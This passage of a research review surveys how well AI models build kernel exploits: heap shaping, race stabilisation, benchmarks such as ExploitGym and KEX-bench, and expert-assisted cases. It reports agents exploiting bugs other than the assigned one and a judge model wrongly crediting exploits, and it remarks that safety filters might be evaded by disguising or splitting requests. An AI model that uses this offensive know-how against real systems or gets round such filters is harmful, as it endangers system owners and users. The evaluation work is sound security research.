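On the ten tasks that only Claude Code solved, the model made 1,800 tool calls in OpenCode, compared with 878 in Claude Code, and ran its programs more than three times as often. But in OpenCode it reached the call limit on six of the tasks and submitted a result for final checking on only five, while in Claude Code it submitted one on all ten. Jang and colleagues think Claude Code was better at getting the model from an experiment to a checked result, but they examined the logs only afterwards and did not test this explanation.

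Claude Code's advantage on Linux came mostly from the leaks, where it solved six of nine and OpenCode solved none. OpenCode did slightly better at control of execution, and it led on Windows by 6 tasks to 5. Neither scaffold was consistently better, but the Linux gap is as large as many gaps between models, so a model's poor score on kernel exploitation may be due only to its scaffold.

Lee and Brumley found a smaller effect in V8. They first ran every model in the same simple scaffold, in which GPT-5.5 gained control of execution on one bug but never ran code of its own. In Codex, it did run its own code on that bug, and the average cost per attempt fell from $51 to $10. They also sent the models reminders during their work, such as a warning that the budget was running low. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 built basic primitives for 22 bugs instead of 13, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped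 from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors.

### Why the Windows scores are so low

The 11 pairings made 220 attempts on Windows without a reference trigger and succeeded three times, on two vulnerabilities. They succeeded 33 times with a trigger, but the strongest pairings still left 11 of the 20 vulnerabilities unsolved.

Most of the Windows failures happened at an earlier stage than those on Linux. In 14 of Opus 4.6's 19 failures without a reference trigger, the model never triggered the bug. Because there were few crashes to work from, the low scores are weak evidence of how well models convert a Windows crash into a primitive.

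Working from decompiled code instead of source is an obvious possible reason for the gap, but KEX-bench cannot confirm it because the Windows tasks also used a different primitive, different debugging tools and a more complicated arrangement of virtual machines. Jang and colleagues say the gap cannot be attributed to the operating system. Separating these causes would require testing the same primitive on both systems or withholding the source code on Linux.

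Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that a stronger, unreleased model developed against several systems. The Linux attack let an outsider run their own code on the machine, while the Windows attack could only knock the machine out of service. This is at most a hint that Windows remains harder, since there is only one example of each and both are attacks over a network.

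### What stronger models changed

The models in KEX-bench were no longer the strongest when the results appeared. Lee and Brumley's study gives a better idea of how quickly the gap between crashes and primitives can close, because it includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public.

Each of Lee and Brumley's 41 V8 bugs has a series of stages. After triggering the bug, a model has to build primitives inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off region of memory meant to contain the damage from such bugs. It then has to reach memory outside the sandbox and finally run its own code. Each model had three attempts per bug, of up to 300 turns each, and its best result counted.

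| Model | Triggered the bug (of 41) | Built primitives inside the sandbox | Built primitives outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |

Like most of the models in KEX-bench, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced many crashes but far fewer primitives. Mythos Preview built a primitive for nearly every bug it could trigger. Its attempts cost an average of $204 each, compared with $30 for Opus 4.7, but money does not seem to have held the other models back, since they often stalled with plenty of turns left.

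V8 differs from a kernel, whose memory changes under the influence of every other program on the machine. Still, the central skill is similar, and it improved sharply from one model to another. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison with KEX-bench's best model. It reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 vulnerabilities that includes Linux kernel bugs and requires a complete exploit. Opus 4.6 succeeded 15 times and Mythos Preview 157 times. The paper's five named contributors all work at Anthropic, which makes both models and ran these trials.

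Opus 4.6 built more than half of the Linux primitives required by KEX-bench, but Anthropic reported that in its internal tests the model had a success rate near 0% at developing exploits on its own. Although those tests were not limited to kernels, they suggest that a single primitive, built with a debugger and a verifier, can still be far from a working attack. According to *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), an agent attacking a hardened Linux kernel still needed a human expert's help with the heap layout.

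## Can models arrange the kernel heap?

An attacker can shape the kernel heap only indirectly, by prompting the kernel to create and release objects. The allocator, the part of the kernel that assigns heap memory, picks the slot for each object. A model can read the allocator's source code, but it also needs information about the allocator's state on a running machine, most of which the kernel hides from ordinary users.

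### Why the layout is hard to control

*Playing for K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem besides disturbance from other programs. On a machine with several processors, each processor keeps its own list of free slots. If the kernel moves the attacker's program to another processor, which it does more often on a busy machine, the program's next requests draw on a different list and the layout it prepared may be useless.

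Even experts often misjudge which techniques make heap exploits more reliable. Zeng and colleagues interviewed 11 kernel exploit developers about five common techniques, then tested the techniques on exploits for 17 real vulnerabilities. The developers had written an average of 24 complete exploits each. Seven of them thought that one popular technique worked for every type of heap bug. In the tests it helped only with out-of-bounds bugs, and misusing it made exploits for use-after-free bugs less reliable. Zeng and colleagues used their measurements to design a combination of techniques, which raised reliability by 136% on average and beat the professionals' own efforts by 68%.

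Such mistakes probably last because a failed attempt reveals so little about what went wrong. Some of the written advice a language model learned from is therefore mistaken, but an agent with a test machine can run an exploit hundreds of times and measure what each change does, which is tedious for a person.

Newer kernels also separate objects that used to share memory. Linux traditionally sorted most heap objects only by size, so an attacker could use almost any object of about the right size, even one from a distant part of the kernel. *Per-call-site slab caches for heap-spraying protection* (Corbet, 2024) describes two defences that developers had merged by then. The first, in Linux 6.6, keeps 16 sets of pools and randomly assigns each place in the code that requests memory to one set, so any two places have a 1 in 16 chance of sharing. The second, in Linux 6.11, sets aside separate pools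 for memory that user programs can fill with their own data, but developers have to identify the risky requests by hand. Kees Cook, who wrote the second defence, also proposed giving each requesting place its own pools. That would protect more but use more memory, and the number of pools grew about fivefold on the kernel Cook tried.

Both merged defences are optional. Openwall's *Slab allocator hardening and cross-cache attacks* (2025), a mailing-list post, reports that a kernel for Ubuntu Server 24.04 ships with both switched on, which defeats naive attempts to refill freed memory. It also announces a new way to exploit a use-after-free, developed on that kernel. The defences evidently make older techniques fail without making heap arrangement impossible. This matters for models because many of the published exploits they could have learned from predate these defences.

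### What tools automated before language models

Researchers had automated parts of heap exploitation well before language models could help. Their tools used fuzzing and symbolic execution, which runs code with unknowns instead of concrete values to work out which inputs would lead to a given result.

*FUZE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) started from a program that triggered a use-after-free bug and looked for system calls that made the kernel use the freed memory in ways that might help an attacker. On 15 real vulnerabilities, it found additional ways to exploit the bugs and helped bypass some protections, but an analyst still had to finish the exploit. Kurmus and colleagues credit FUZE with working out what a bug allows and helping to choose a strategy, but not with producing a complete exploit.

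Chen and Xing (2019) wrote in *Slake* that analysts usually did not know which kernel objects and system calls were useful, or how to obtain the heap layout they wanted. Their tool, SLAKE, catalogued candidate objects by analysing the kernel's code, then used fuzzing to find system calls that created, released or used each one. It assembled these calls into a sequence that produced the layout required by a known exploitation method. Chen and Xing tested it on 27 vulnerabilities. Kurmus and colleagues judge that it could arrange the heap for most use-after-free bugs, but they count this as only part of devising a strategy. SLAKE was limited to the exploitation methods its designers had modelled. A catalogue of this kind also goes out of date quickly, and Kurmus and colleagues name poor portability between kernel versions as a problem for the whole field.

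*KOOBE* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2020) dealt with out-of-bounds writes. It also needed a trigger, and it worked out how far past the end of an object the bug could write, how many bytes, and with what values. A trigger often shows only part of what the bug can do. One trigger wrote a fixed value that was no use to an attacker, but an extra system call beforehand would have let the attacker choose the value. KOOBE searched for such hidden abilities and then checked whether any object in its collection would be worth overwriting. It found candidate strategies for 11 of 17 vulnerabilities, and the researchers built working exploits from all 11. Only five of the 17 had public exploits at the time.

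KOOBE assumed that an attacker could place the chosen object beside the faulty one by known methods. Chen and colleagues thought this was almost always possible, because the allocator was deterministic and objects of the same size normally shared a pool. That was reasonable in 2020, but the newer defences undermine the assumption about shared pools. The study also left bypassing KASLR and similar protections to other tools.

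Each of these systems used some expert knowledge that its designers had written down, and couldn't handle cases that knowledge didn't cover. A language model might go further if it can choose sensibly in cases nobody has modelled.

### PrimSynth's mixture of models and tools

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMSYNTH*, combine language models with the older kind of tool. Their system, PrimSynth, has three agents:

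- The discovery agent gathers what is publicly known about a vulnerability, including the patch and any published exploit code, partly by searching the web.
- The validation agent uses the directed fuzzer SyzDirect to reach the bug. It then checks the proposed primitives with a memory-error detector, a debugger and a program that analyses the layout of kernel objects.
- The synthesis agent turns confirmed steps into code. If the tools confirm every condition for a step, it fills in a template. If something does not match, a language model proposes another object or another route.

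The resulting code goes back to the validation agent, which runs it on a freshly restarted machine. If the run fails, the system returns to whichever stage seems to be at fault and keeps the facts it has already confirmed.

Wang and colleagues tested PrimSynth on 16 Linux vulnerabilities, 12 of which had public exploit code. For each step from one primitive to the next, PrimSynth has to satisfy four kinds of condition: the right object, the right order of operations, a suitable environment, and evidence that the step worked. The paper reports that it turned an average of 82.4% of these conditions into working code for bugs with public exploit code, and 61.3% for those without. These figures are not exploit success rates, since a chain that met three of the four conditions at every step would score 75% and still fail. Averaging the paper's own results for individual bugs also gives lower figures,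 about 75% and 53%.

To see how much the published code helped, Wang and colleagues withheld information in stages.

| Information given to PrimSynth | Conditions turned into code, by bug | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The fullest available, normally complete exploit code and its strategy | 42–88% | Full chain for 11 bugs, trigger for 5 |
| Exploit code with important details removed | 32–72% | Partial chains or unstable triggers |
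| The patch and an inferred chain of primitives | 22–58% | At most a trigger or an inferred primitive |
| The type of bug and the affected component | 12–32% | A guess at the type or location of the bug |

PrimSynth completed a chain only when it had a complete exploit to work from, so the experiment mostly measured how well it could rebuild known exploits. Wang and colleagues report complete success in 3.8 of 10 attempts for the four bugs without public code, compared with 7.2 of 10 for the others. But their results for those four list only a trigger, and the reference chain for each ends at the initial error, so "success" there may mean only reproducing that error.

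The details needed for heap shaping mattered most. Removing hints about which objects to target lowered the share of satisfied conditions by 30–35%, the largest drop for any missing information. Removing the order of the steps lowered it by 18–22%. The tools could supply some of the missing information. On six bugs, the discovery agent alone identified 45% of the suitable objects, and adding the fuzzer and the layout analysis raised that to 96%.

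Removing agents had an even clearer effect. Wang and colleagues tested four versions of the system on five bugs, scoring each version out of ten per bug. The full system scored 29 out of 50 in total. It scored 21 without the discovery agent, 12 without the validation agent, and 1 with only the synthesis agent. A model that writes heap code without checking it against a running kernel evidently achieves very little, even on bugs whose exploits have been public for years.

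The comparison with earlier systems is less informative. It tests PrimSynth against two program-analysis tools, KOOBE and AlphaEXP, on six bugs. KOOBE produced no validated strategy for any of them, but two were of types it was not designed to handle. AlphaEXP, a 2023 system that identifies kernel objects worth corrupting, found suitable objects for four of the bugs but does not try to build a chain. PrimSynth met 77% of the conditions on average, but this measure has no real equivalent for the other two tools. A general coding agent with a debugger would have been a better comparison.

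The test conditions also made the heap easier to arrange than it is on a current machine. All the experiments assumed that the processor features that block the kernel from accessing user programs' memory were off or permissive. An attacker can then keep some of the necessary data in their own program's memory, where no heap shaping is needed. Also, 12 of the 16 bugs date from 2022 or earlier, before Linux had either of the separation defences that Corbet describes.

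Wang and colleagues report that a complete PrimSynth run takes 72 seconds on average. SyzDirect took hours to trigger most bugs in its own tests, so PrimSynth presumably had much of the answer at the start of most runs. Wang and colleagues present PrimSynth as a way to help security teams decide which bugs to fix first, and do not claim that it replaces expert judgment.

### An exploit that needed an expert

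*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, an October 2026 paper from Arizona State University, describes a more realistic test. The researchers found a new bug in Linux's networking code with the help of a language model, exploited it on a kernelCTF machine and won $10,000. The bug made the kernel free the same memory twice if two operations overlapped. It had survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing.

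The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, handled the early work well. The fuzzer had produced a crash report but no program that reproduced the crash reliably. The agent worked out that a race condition caused the crash and wrote a program to confirm it. This took several hours and many failed attempts, but no manual effort.

For the exploit, the researchers gave the agent a collection of public and private techniques and guided it through the harder parts. It got stuck twice. The first time, a protection detected the second release and killed the agent's program before it could put anything useful in the freed memory. The agent spent two days looking for a way around this. A human expert then read the code and found one that used a part of the kernel unrelated to the bug.

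The second problem was refilling the freed memory. The agent tried well-known methods from public exploits, but they relied on objects that this kernel kept in different pools from the freed memory. It discovered each mismatch only when an attempt failed. The researchers said a trained expert would have ruled these methods out beforehand. They explained the state of the allocator and told the agent which kind of object to use instead. The agent then completed the exploit itself, running its own code in the kernel despite KASLR and other protections.

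The agent could therefore carry out a heap strategy but had trouble choosing one. This fits with the same model's success on the heap tasks in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, which provided ready-made objects but required controlled access to heap data, not just a crash. On the kernelCTF machine, the agent had to find its own objects, and its knowledge of older exploits misled it. It could have checked much of what it needed in the kernel's source before running anything.

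The expert chose the objects for the agent, which was the step where it had failed. The rest of the run is therefore no evidence that Opus 4.6 could have made that choice given only an accurate description of the allocator. The people helping were also unusually well qualified, since three of the paper's contributors had worked on *Playing for K(H)eaps*.

### Is the expert still necessary?

The Arizona State researchers conclude that on a hardened Linux kernel "human expertise remains necessary for complex vulnerabilities at critical steps". A model reportedly exploited FreeBSD without help, but the researchers set that report aside because FreeBSD lacks KASLR by default and so presents fewer obstacles.

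This is a fair description of the researchers' own experience, but as a general claim it rests on one bug and one model. Their paper is mainly about finding vulnerabilities, and they say they did not study automated exploit generation. They did not test whether the agent would have succeeded if left alone for another week. They also acknowledge that their model lacked the security specialisation of models such as Mythos and Fable 5. This matters a great deal because, in Anthropic's trials on ExploitGym, Mythos Preview built more than ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6.

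A month later, *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) provided a direct counterexample using only publicly available models. Its agents attacked Android, whose kernel derives from Linux, from inside an ordinary app with the usual protections on. The agents first reproduced 38 memory-safety bugs from public patches. Shehada and Qian then gave them a short prompt to gain root access, with no exploitation techniques, templates or expert advice. The agents produced 17 exploits that passed an independent check, and the median exploit worked in 90% of trials on freshly started machines.

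Expert help is therefore not necessary in general, even on a protected kernel. The reliability figure suggests that the agents could control the heap, because an exploit that depended on a poorly controlled heap would fail much more often. It doesn't prove that they shaped the heap in every case, since some memory errors can be exploited with little or no shaping. The agents also had root access to their development machines, so they could inspect kernel state that an ordinary user cannot see. This reduced their need for someone to explain what the allocator was doing. It is a realistic advantage, because attackers can usually set up a copy of their target too.

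Shehada and Qian found established techniques in the agents' code, along with some that appear to be new. They note that OpenAI had also reported new techniques for Linux, without giving details. If these techniques do prove to be new, stronger models can do more than try known techniques until one works, which is roughly what Opus 4.6 was doing when the expert stepped in. The agents still failed to produce a verified exploit for 21 of the 38 bugs. Some of those attempts might have succeeded with an expert's help, but some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit from inside an app.

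## Can models win timing races reliably?

A race condition is a bug that occurs only when two operations overlap in a particular way. The kernel runs on several processors at once, so one processor may look up an object while another deletes it. Locks are supposed to prevent this by making one operation wait for the other. If a developer leaves out a lock, or protects the same object with two different ones, the first processor can hold a pointer to memory that the second has just released. Exploit developers call the interval in which this can happen the race window. It may last only a few instructions, and the code works correctly the rest of the time, so the bug can go unnoticed for years.

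A trigger needs the two operations to overlap once, on a test kernel whose memory-error detector reports the bad access. An exploit often needs something else to happen in the same window. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes a Linux race in which releasing an object early did no damage by itself, because the kernel checked whether the object was still in use and dropped it if not. The attacker also had to get new data into the released memory before that check, so the exploit needed three events in the right order instead of the two needed for a trigger.

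### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt wins the race with probability p, crashes the machine with probability c, and otherwise changes nothing. The attacker keeps trying until a win or a crash. The chance of winning on the first attempt is p, on the second it is (1 − p − c)p, and so on. Adding these up gives an overall chance of winning of p/(p + c).

| Chance of winning per attempt (p) | Chance of crashing per attempt (c) | Chance of winning before a crash | Average attempts until a win or a crash |
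|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 33 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% | 48 |
| 20% | 1% | 95% | 5 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 67% | 333 |

The odds of winning the race before crashing the machine depend only on the ratio of p, the chance that an attempt wins, to c, the chance that it causes a crash. Cutting crashes to a tenth therefore helps as much as winning ten times as often. Race stabilisation aims to raise p and lower c. If failed attempts never crash the machine, even a tiny p is enough for an attacker with plenty of time.

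Real exploits are more complicated than this. A failed attempt may leave damage that raises c on later attempts. The attacker must also complete further steps after winning the race. If those steps work 90% of the time, a 95% chance of winning the race becomes an 86% chance of gaining root.

Small crash rates take a lot of testing to measure. To be 95% confident that the crash rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a crash. Some debugging tools can also change the timing that the developer is trying to study, because a memory-error detector slows the kernel down and a debugger halts it. PT SWARM's *Kernel-hack-drill and a new approach to exploiting CVE-2024-50264* says that a bug demands significant time and effort when it involves races, crashes the system and restricts what a researcher can do.

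### An intern, an AI and a race in traffic control

The race that STAR Labs describes, CVE-2026-53264, is in Linux's traffic control code, which decides when and in what order network packets leave the machine. *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) identifies the researcher as Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the Singapore company who had not worked on the Linux kernel before.

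Lee used AI in finding the bug, writing a program that made the memory-error detector report it, and improving the race. Lee found the AI useful for trying things quickly but wrote that it had "clear blind spots" and reasoned poorly at times. Lee's own judgement remained crucial, especially for fine adjustments.

Three changes cut the time needed to win the race from more than 15 minutes to around five seconds. One was a general technique that someone else had already published. Lee does not name the AI model or say which of the changes, if any, it proposed. Mascellino mentions the AI's help with the race and then says that "separately" optimisation brought the time down, which could suggest that Lee achieved the speed-up alone, but that distinction does not appear in Lee's own account.

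Such a speed-up also helps during development, because any step after the race can be tested in the real exploit only when the race succeeds. Watching 100 successes takes more than a day at 15 minutes each, but about eight minutes at five seconds each. If the AI did contribute to the speed-up, it also made the rest of the exploit easier to develop.

Lee seems to have done most of the work in the later steps, since Lee describes them in the first person and does not list them among the uses of AI. They included choosing what to put in the released memory, gaining control of the kernel and tracking down a crash that occurred after the attack had succeeded. Lee also had to change how the program reached the bug, because the first version that proved the bug existed relied on operations open only to administrators, which made it useless for privilege escalation. The final route works for an ordinary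 user, but only on systems that let such users create user namespaces, an optional feature that opens more of the kernel to them.

Lee ran the finished exploit ten times in a row on a laptop, and it gained root every time. A program with a true success rate of only 74% would still succeed in all ten runs about one time in twenty, so the test shows that the exploit is fairly reliable but not that it would reach, say, 97%. Six of the runs took between 9 and 11 seconds and the other four between 47 and 111. Lee thought the slow runs probably happened because the processor slowed down as it overheated. This may be only part of the explanation, because Lee let the laptop cool after the seventh run and the next two were still slow.

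All of these figures come from Lee's own tests. Lee wrote the exploit for TyphoonPwn 2026, a contest that gave each entrant three attempts within 30 minutes, so a race that took over 15 minutes to win would have been risky. Lee was drawn to go eighth of 11, and the organisers closed the category after three earlier entrants won, so nobody ran the exploit at the event. According to Mascellino, an AI system called KyleBot had independently reported the same bug two days before the contest. This supports Lee's view that AI could find the bug without much guidance, but it isn't evidence that KyleBot could have exploited it.

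### Does GhostLock's 97% come from winning a race?

GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is a use-after-free that had been in Linux since 2011. It lets an ordinary user become root on nearly every major distribution and break out of a container. Kernel developers fixed it in April 2026, and Nebula Security published the details and a working exploit in July. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the exploit succeeded 97% of the time and took about five seconds in Nebula's tests, and that Google paid the company $92,337 through kernelCTF. That time covers the whole attack, whereas Lee's five seconds cover only hitting the race.

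Nebula Security (2026) credits the discovery to VEGA, its AI system for finding bugs. The Hacker News attributes the exploit to "Nebula's team" and doesn't say whether VEGA helped. VEGA may have helped, because Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026), the company's account of an earlier Linux bug, describes a research pipeline that is based on language models and includes "exploit generation". But that account doesn't show whether the company used the pipeline for this exploit, or how much of the work the pipeline did. The 97% success rate should therefore be attributed to Nebula rather than to VEGA.

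GhostLock may also have little to do with races. Arghire, in *15-Year-Old Linux Vulnerability ‘GhostLock’ Earns Researchers $92k From Google*, traces the bug to a clean-up function written as if it always acts for the task now running. When the function is instead cleaning up for a different, sleeping task, it clears the wrong record, and the kernel keeps a pointer to memory that it has released. Neither Arghire nor The Hacker News describes this as a race. Getting several threads into the right state takes some coordination, but that is different from hitting a window a few instructions wide.

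The success rate depends heavily on how the kernel is configured. *Re* (Vega Agent, 2026), a mailing-list reply from a Nebula address, explains that the bug gives the attacker one restricted write and no address leak. The exploit therefore needs a separate way past KASLR. The reply adds that an optional protection, which randomises the position of some of the kernel's working memory, would limit even the best version of the attack to a success rate below 2%. It is unclear whether a person or the AI system wrote the reply.

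A low success rate would protect a server well, because a failed attempt may crash it and alert the owner. It would do less to stop people from breaking the restrictions on a phone they own, because they can restart it and try again. At 2% per attempt, 50 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success.

### A race that Mythos missed

Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242), a Linux bug also made public in July 2026, is a better example of a difficult race. Jaeyoung Chung, a doctoral student at Seoul National University, found and exploited it. *CVE-2026-46242 ("Bad Epoll") local privilege escalation on Linux, including Android* (Schaumann, 2026) reproduces Chung's description. The race window is only about six instructions wide, and an ordinary attempt almost never hits it. Chung's exploit still succeeds 99% of the time on one kernelCTF system and 98% on another.

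Chung made wins more frequent and brought the crash rate close to zero, since failed attempts leave the kernel running. The description doesn't mention AI help, so the result gives at least a rough idea of what a skilled researcher can achieve. This case also shows the gap between triggering a race and exploiting it. When the description appeared, Chung's program could already trigger the bug on a Pixel 10 phone, but the exploit to gain root on that phone was unfinished.

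A single change to Linux in 2023 introduced two races into the same code, which is only about 2,500 lines long. *Bad Epoll* points out that Anthropic's Mythos found one but missed the other. Chung offers two guesses about why. The missed race has a narrow window, which makes the necessary order of events hard to imagine, and the memory-error detector usually doesn't report it once developers have fixed the first bug. Mythos may have noticed something suspicious but lacked enough evidence to report it.

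If the second guess is right, the same problem could affect exploitation. An agent learns from the results of its experiments, so it can learn very little from a race that rarely occurs and leaves no report when it does. But a silent detector does not always prevent discovery. Vega Agent reports that VEGA found the GhostLock bug even though the current detector can't catch errors like it either, because developers removed the relevant check in 2019.

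People also find this race hard to reason about. Chung reported it in February 2026. The kernel maintainers' first patch didn't fully fix it, and the correct fix came two months later.

### What controlled studies have measured

Pu and colleagues' test of K-REPRO is the clearest comparison of races with other bugs. GPT-5.1 Codex Max triggered race bugs less than half as often as other bugs. If races were no harder, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than 1% of the time. But a single crash counted as a success. The test did not measure how often the model's programs won the race or how often they would have crashed a normal machine at the wrong moment, so it provides almost no evidence about stabilisation.

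The other evidence is mostly indirect. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, exact timing was one of the likely obstacles in the Windows tasks that agents failed. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Opus 4.6 confirmed the race without human help. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview exploited race conditions in Linux, but a few successful exploits don't show how often its attempts succeed.

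There seems to be no controlled study of race stabilisation itself. Such a study could give models a set of race bugs with working triggers and remove the other difficulties, for example by supplying the kernel's address and the heap objects to use. It would then run each finished program a few hundred times on freshly booted machines and record the wins, crashes and time taken. Running the original triggers the same way would show how much the models had improved them, and expert-written exploits would provide a standard for comparison.

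Until someone does this, the case for models rests largely on published successes, which are a biased sample. Researchers have much less reason to write up a race that an agent failed to win after a week than one won in five seconds. Without reports of those failures, nobody can tell whether Lee's experience is typical.

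## Given a trigger, can models build the whole exploit?

A model that can build one primitive or win one race still has to combine all the stages into a single program that gains root access. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as the video processor FFmpeg, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine, and 193 in the Linux kernel. In each task, an agent received a trigger and had to extend it into a working exploit.

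Academic researchers designed the test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments, and some of the paper's contributors work at these companies.

### What the agent receives

For a kernel task, the agent gets the source code, the compiled kernel and its settings, the trigger, and a written description of the bug. Unlike the agents in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, it doesn't get the patch.

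The kernel bugs come from kernelCTF and syzbot. The kernelCTF bugs already had complete exploits, which the researchers, working with AI agents, reduced to minimal triggers. They also removed the exploitation details from the bug descriptions. For the syzbot bugs, the trigger is the program attached to the fuzzer's report. Some of these bugs may be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown and probably below 193. The published results don't separate the two sources, although failing on a kernelCTF bug is much stronger evidence of a model's limits, because that bug is known to be exploitable.

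The agent works in one virtual machine and attacks another, which it can reset any number of times. A proxy blocks the web except for a few sites for downloading software packages and build tools. The main test switched off the optional protections and gave each model one attempt of up to two hours at each task.

### How the test checks for success

As in kernelCTF, an agent proves success by obtaining a flag. In the kernel tasks, the flag is on a separate disk device that the agent's program has no permission to read. Linux lets an ordinary user act as root inside a user namespace, but this limited root can't open the device either. The flag differs between environments, so an agent can't have memorised it.

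An agent can capture the flag using a different bug from the one it was assigned, so a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the exploit relied on the assigned vulnerability. Across all three kinds of software, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but received credit for 120, and Mythos Preview captured 226 and received credit for 157. In the uncredited cases, the agent had usually come across a more useful flaw near the assigned one. Occasionally it decided that the assigned bug was unexploitable and looked for another by reading the code or, in a few cases, by fuzzing.

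An attacker wouldn't care which bug worked, so the flag counts may better indicate what these agents could do to an outdated machine. They are weaker evidence that the agents can discover new bugs, because the software was old and, as Wang, Schiller and colleagues point out, the models may already have had information about other flaws in it.

Two people checked the judges' verdicts on 58 attempts. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched theirs every time. Opus 4.6's matched on 56, and in the other two it wrongly gave credit for an exploit of an unrelated bug. This matters a little for Mythos Preview, because only an Anthropic judge scored its attempts. Two judges scored most other models' attempts, and people settled the disagreements. If the judge wrongly accepted unrelated exploits at the same rate (2 in 28), about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false.

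### The kernel results

| Model | All tasks (of 898) | Kernel tasks, protections off (of 193) | Kernel tasks still solved with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

The other three models, including Opus 4.7, solved no kernel tasks.

Mythos Preview solved about 21% of the tasks in ordinary programs and in V8, but only 6% of the kernel tasks. GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks in ordinary programs (14%) and V8 (15%), but more in the kernel (11%). With one attempt per task, the difference between GPT-5.5's 22 solved kernel tasks and Mythos Preview's 12 could be luck, but luck can't explain the gap between these two models and all the others.

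The change is especially clear in the two OpenAI models, whose tested versions are dated only seven weeks apart. The number of kernel exploits rose from 1 to 22, while the overall score only about doubled. A jump like this doesn't require a large improvement in any one skill. If an exploit needs five steps and a model gets each one right 35% of the time, it will finish about 0.5% of its exploits. At 65%, it will finish about 12%. Real steps aren't independent, and five is only an illustrative number, but this effect is one reason a model can fail at almost every kernel exploit shortly before it starts to succeed.

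GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task over the whole benchmark, or about $260 for each of its 120 successful exploits once failed attempts are included. The cost per kernel exploit may well be higher, since GPT-5.5 succeeded less often on kernel tasks, but the paper doesn't break costs down by type of software. It gives no costs for Mythos Preview.

An ordinary customer wouldn't have obtained these results, because Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran the tests under programmes that switch off the companies' safety filters for approved researchers. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools, and the rest got no further than initial exploration. That test used a plain request for an exploit, so it doesn't show whether the filters would stop someone who disguises the request or splits it into harmless-looking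 parts.

### What the protections did

The kernel tasks have two optional protections: KASLR and a setting that stops ordinary users from creating user namespaces. The benchmark can switch each one separately, but the published results cover only the two together. After the main test, the researchers reran each model on the tasks it had solved, with the protections on. Across all models, 12 of 36 kernel successes (33%) survived, compared with 15% in ordinary programs and 23% in V8. The protections differ between the three groups, so the higher kernel rate doesn't mean that the kernel is the worst defended, but turning on both kernel protections was not enough to stop GPT-5.5.

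It would be useful to know whether KASLR or the restriction on user namespaces blocked more exploits. KASLR leaves the bug in place, and a more skilled attacker can leak the address or find a method that doesn't need it. Wang, Schiller and colleagues saw agents do both. Restricting user namespaces can make the faulty code unreachable, and then more skill with that bug won't help. Stronger models will probably recover the 24 lost exploits if most failed because of KASLR, but they won't if most needed user namespaces.

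Some of the 24 may instead have failed by chance. GPT-5.4's repeated runs on KEX-bench showed that an agent that solves a task once won't always solve it again, even under the same conditions. ExploitGym reports no repeat of the successful runs with the protections still off, which would have shown how many successes disappear by chance. The fall from 36 to 12 therefore probably overstates the protections' effect.

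However, the comparison covers only two protections, so it doesn't show how the same agents would do against a kernel with every available protection turned on.

### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6

Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview built root exploits for Linux without human help, including some from known bugs. *Section 3*, which summarizes the cyber chapter of the model's system card (its accompanying safety document), describes the model's exploit work in general as needing "minimal human steering". In ExploitGym, though, Mythos Preview failed on 181 of 193 kernel bugs, with two hours for each and the optional protections off.

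Two hours is a short time for a kernel exploit, which can take human experts weeks, and the agent in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* spent two days on a single obstacle. Wang, Schiller and colleagues therefore ran the two Anthropic models again with a limit of six hours per task. Mythos Preview reached 204 successes over the whole benchmark and was still adding more when time ran out. Opus 4.6 had solved about 15 tasks after half an hour and finished with 16. The researchers didn't report how many of the additional successes were in the kernel.

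The longer run also gives some idea of how much these scores vary. Mythos Preview had solved 127 tasks at the two-hour mark, compared with 157 in the main test. An agent may work differently when it has more time, but a difference of 30 tasks is large enough that small gaps between models deserve little weight.

In the main test, Opus 4.6 averaged 286 model calls per task and Mythos Preview averaged 289, but Mythos Preview solved ten times as many tasks. A shortage of calls therefore doesn't explain Opus 4.6's failures. Mythos Preview did take longer and had some additional instructions, whose effect nobody measured. Anthropic describes Opus 4.6 as having a success rate near 0% at developing exploits by itself, which fits its ExploitGym rates of 1.7% overall and 0.5% on kernel tasks. These sources aren't fully independent, because Anthropic helped produce both models' ExploitGym results.

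### Why Opus 4.6 did so much better on single primitives

The same model built 23 of 25 Linux primitives when given a reference trigger, yet it was almost incapable of building a whole exploit.

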